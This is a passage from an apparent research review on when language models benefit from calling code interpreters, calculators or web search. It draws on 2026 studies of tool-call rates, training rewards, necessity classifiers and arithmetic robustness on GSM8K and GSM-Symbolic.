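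Zeng and colleagues conclude that unnecessary calls make answers worse, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the call rates. They sorted questions into easy and hard by the scores without Python, so some of the drop in accuracy on easy questions and the gain on hard ones would appear even if Python made no difference. GPT-5.2 also used Python on at most a tenth of its easy questions, so those calls could cause a four-point drop only if they turned more than 40% of the answers that involved them from right to wrong.

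Training can make a model run code too often. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for correct final answers, its code calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem on competition maths. When they deducted 0.05 for each call, the model averaged 1.7 calls instead of 5.1 over three maths tests, and its accuracy fell by only one point. Some training still rewards only the final answer, as in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026).

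Models sometimes call the interpreter only to confirm what they have already worked out. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-235B-Thinking uses Python to check its reasoning rather than to solve the problem, and treats this as inefficient. *R1-Code-Interpreter* treats similar checks as a useful skill that the model learned in training. Both views can be right, because a check is worth the extra computation only if the answer has a reasonable chance of being wrong.

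That chance depends on the model as well as the question. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) counts a tool as necessary if a model fails at least once in ten attempts without it. By this measure, different models need tools for different questions, even within the same arithmetic test, so no fixed list of questions that need code would suit every model.

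Prompts only roughly control when models call tools. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), Qwen3 and Llama models made about one to two calls per task by default, even on easy tasks. Asking them to reason before deciding prevented some needless calls, but also some necessary ones.

A model's internal activity may be a better guide to when it needs a tool than its own calling behaviour. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models a calculator for word problems with large numbers. On the same questions, call rates ranged from 5% to 97% across the models. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether it would fail without help. When the classifier was used to decide whether Gemma 3 27B should call the calculator, calls fell from 94% to 29% of questions, and accuracy rose from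 56% to 59%.

With a Mistral model, the classifier raised the call rate from 5% to 43%, but accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. A model that needs a calculator can still use it badly. Wu and colleagues found it much harder to predict whether a call would help than whether the model needed help.

They also tested GPT-5.5 with web search instead of code. It scored 0.85 when it chose whether to search, the same as with no searches, and 0.86 when it always searched. Choosing the better of the answers with and without search in hindsight would have given 0.94. That is somewhat too high a target, because random differences between the two answers also raise it.

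### Does code help with reworded arithmetic?

Writing code had its first clear successes on arithmetic word problems in 2022, but a later experiment suggests that the advantage has disappeared on easy ones. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of school maths questions. Each pair had an original from GSM8K and a version from GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers but keeps the structure. The model answered in words, with a single program, or with a series of short programs whose results it saw along the way.

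| Method | Original questions | Changed questions | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step programs | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Code did not make the answers more robust. Accuracy dropped by 1.3 points with reasoning in words, 1.7 points with one program and 1.4 points with step-by-step programs. These differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.096), so the experiment also doesn't show that code made the answers less robust.

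The 1,000 pairs include many variants of the same questions, so one question can strongly affect the results. For one question that appears 11 times, both code methods failed nine of the changed versions, while reasoning in words failed two. Without that question, about 16 answers would go from right to wrong with either reasoning in words or step-by-step programs, and about 22 with single programs.

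The question is also ambiguous. Allan buys 60 cannoli, bringing his total to 100, and also buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he bought or the 100 he now has. Some of the failures may therefore come from reasonable readings of the question.

Kutakh suggests that Haiku can now do this arithmetic reliably in words, which leaves little for an interpreter to improve, while a program still fails if it misrepresents the question. Step-by-step code didn't prevent such mistakes. It gave 6 hours instead of 3 on all eight copies of the original question about the time a man spends writing letters. However, school problems need only a few calculations, so this result is weak evidence about graph algorithms that take hundreds of steps.

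The high scores also cast doubt on one row of the table from Zeng and colleagues. Haiku answered 97.9% of the original GSM8K questions correctly in words in Kutakh's test, but only 71% of the easy ones in Zeng and colleagues' test. The prompt or grading in the latter test probably lowered its score.

GSM-Symbolic is a less clean test than it seems. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that its questions contain larger numbers than the originals. When they retested 20 open-weight models, only half showed a significant change in accuracy, and the larger numbers explained about half of those cases. Larger numbers should favour code, as they did in the 2022 experiments, but Haiku lost no more accuracy when reasoning in words than when writing Python.
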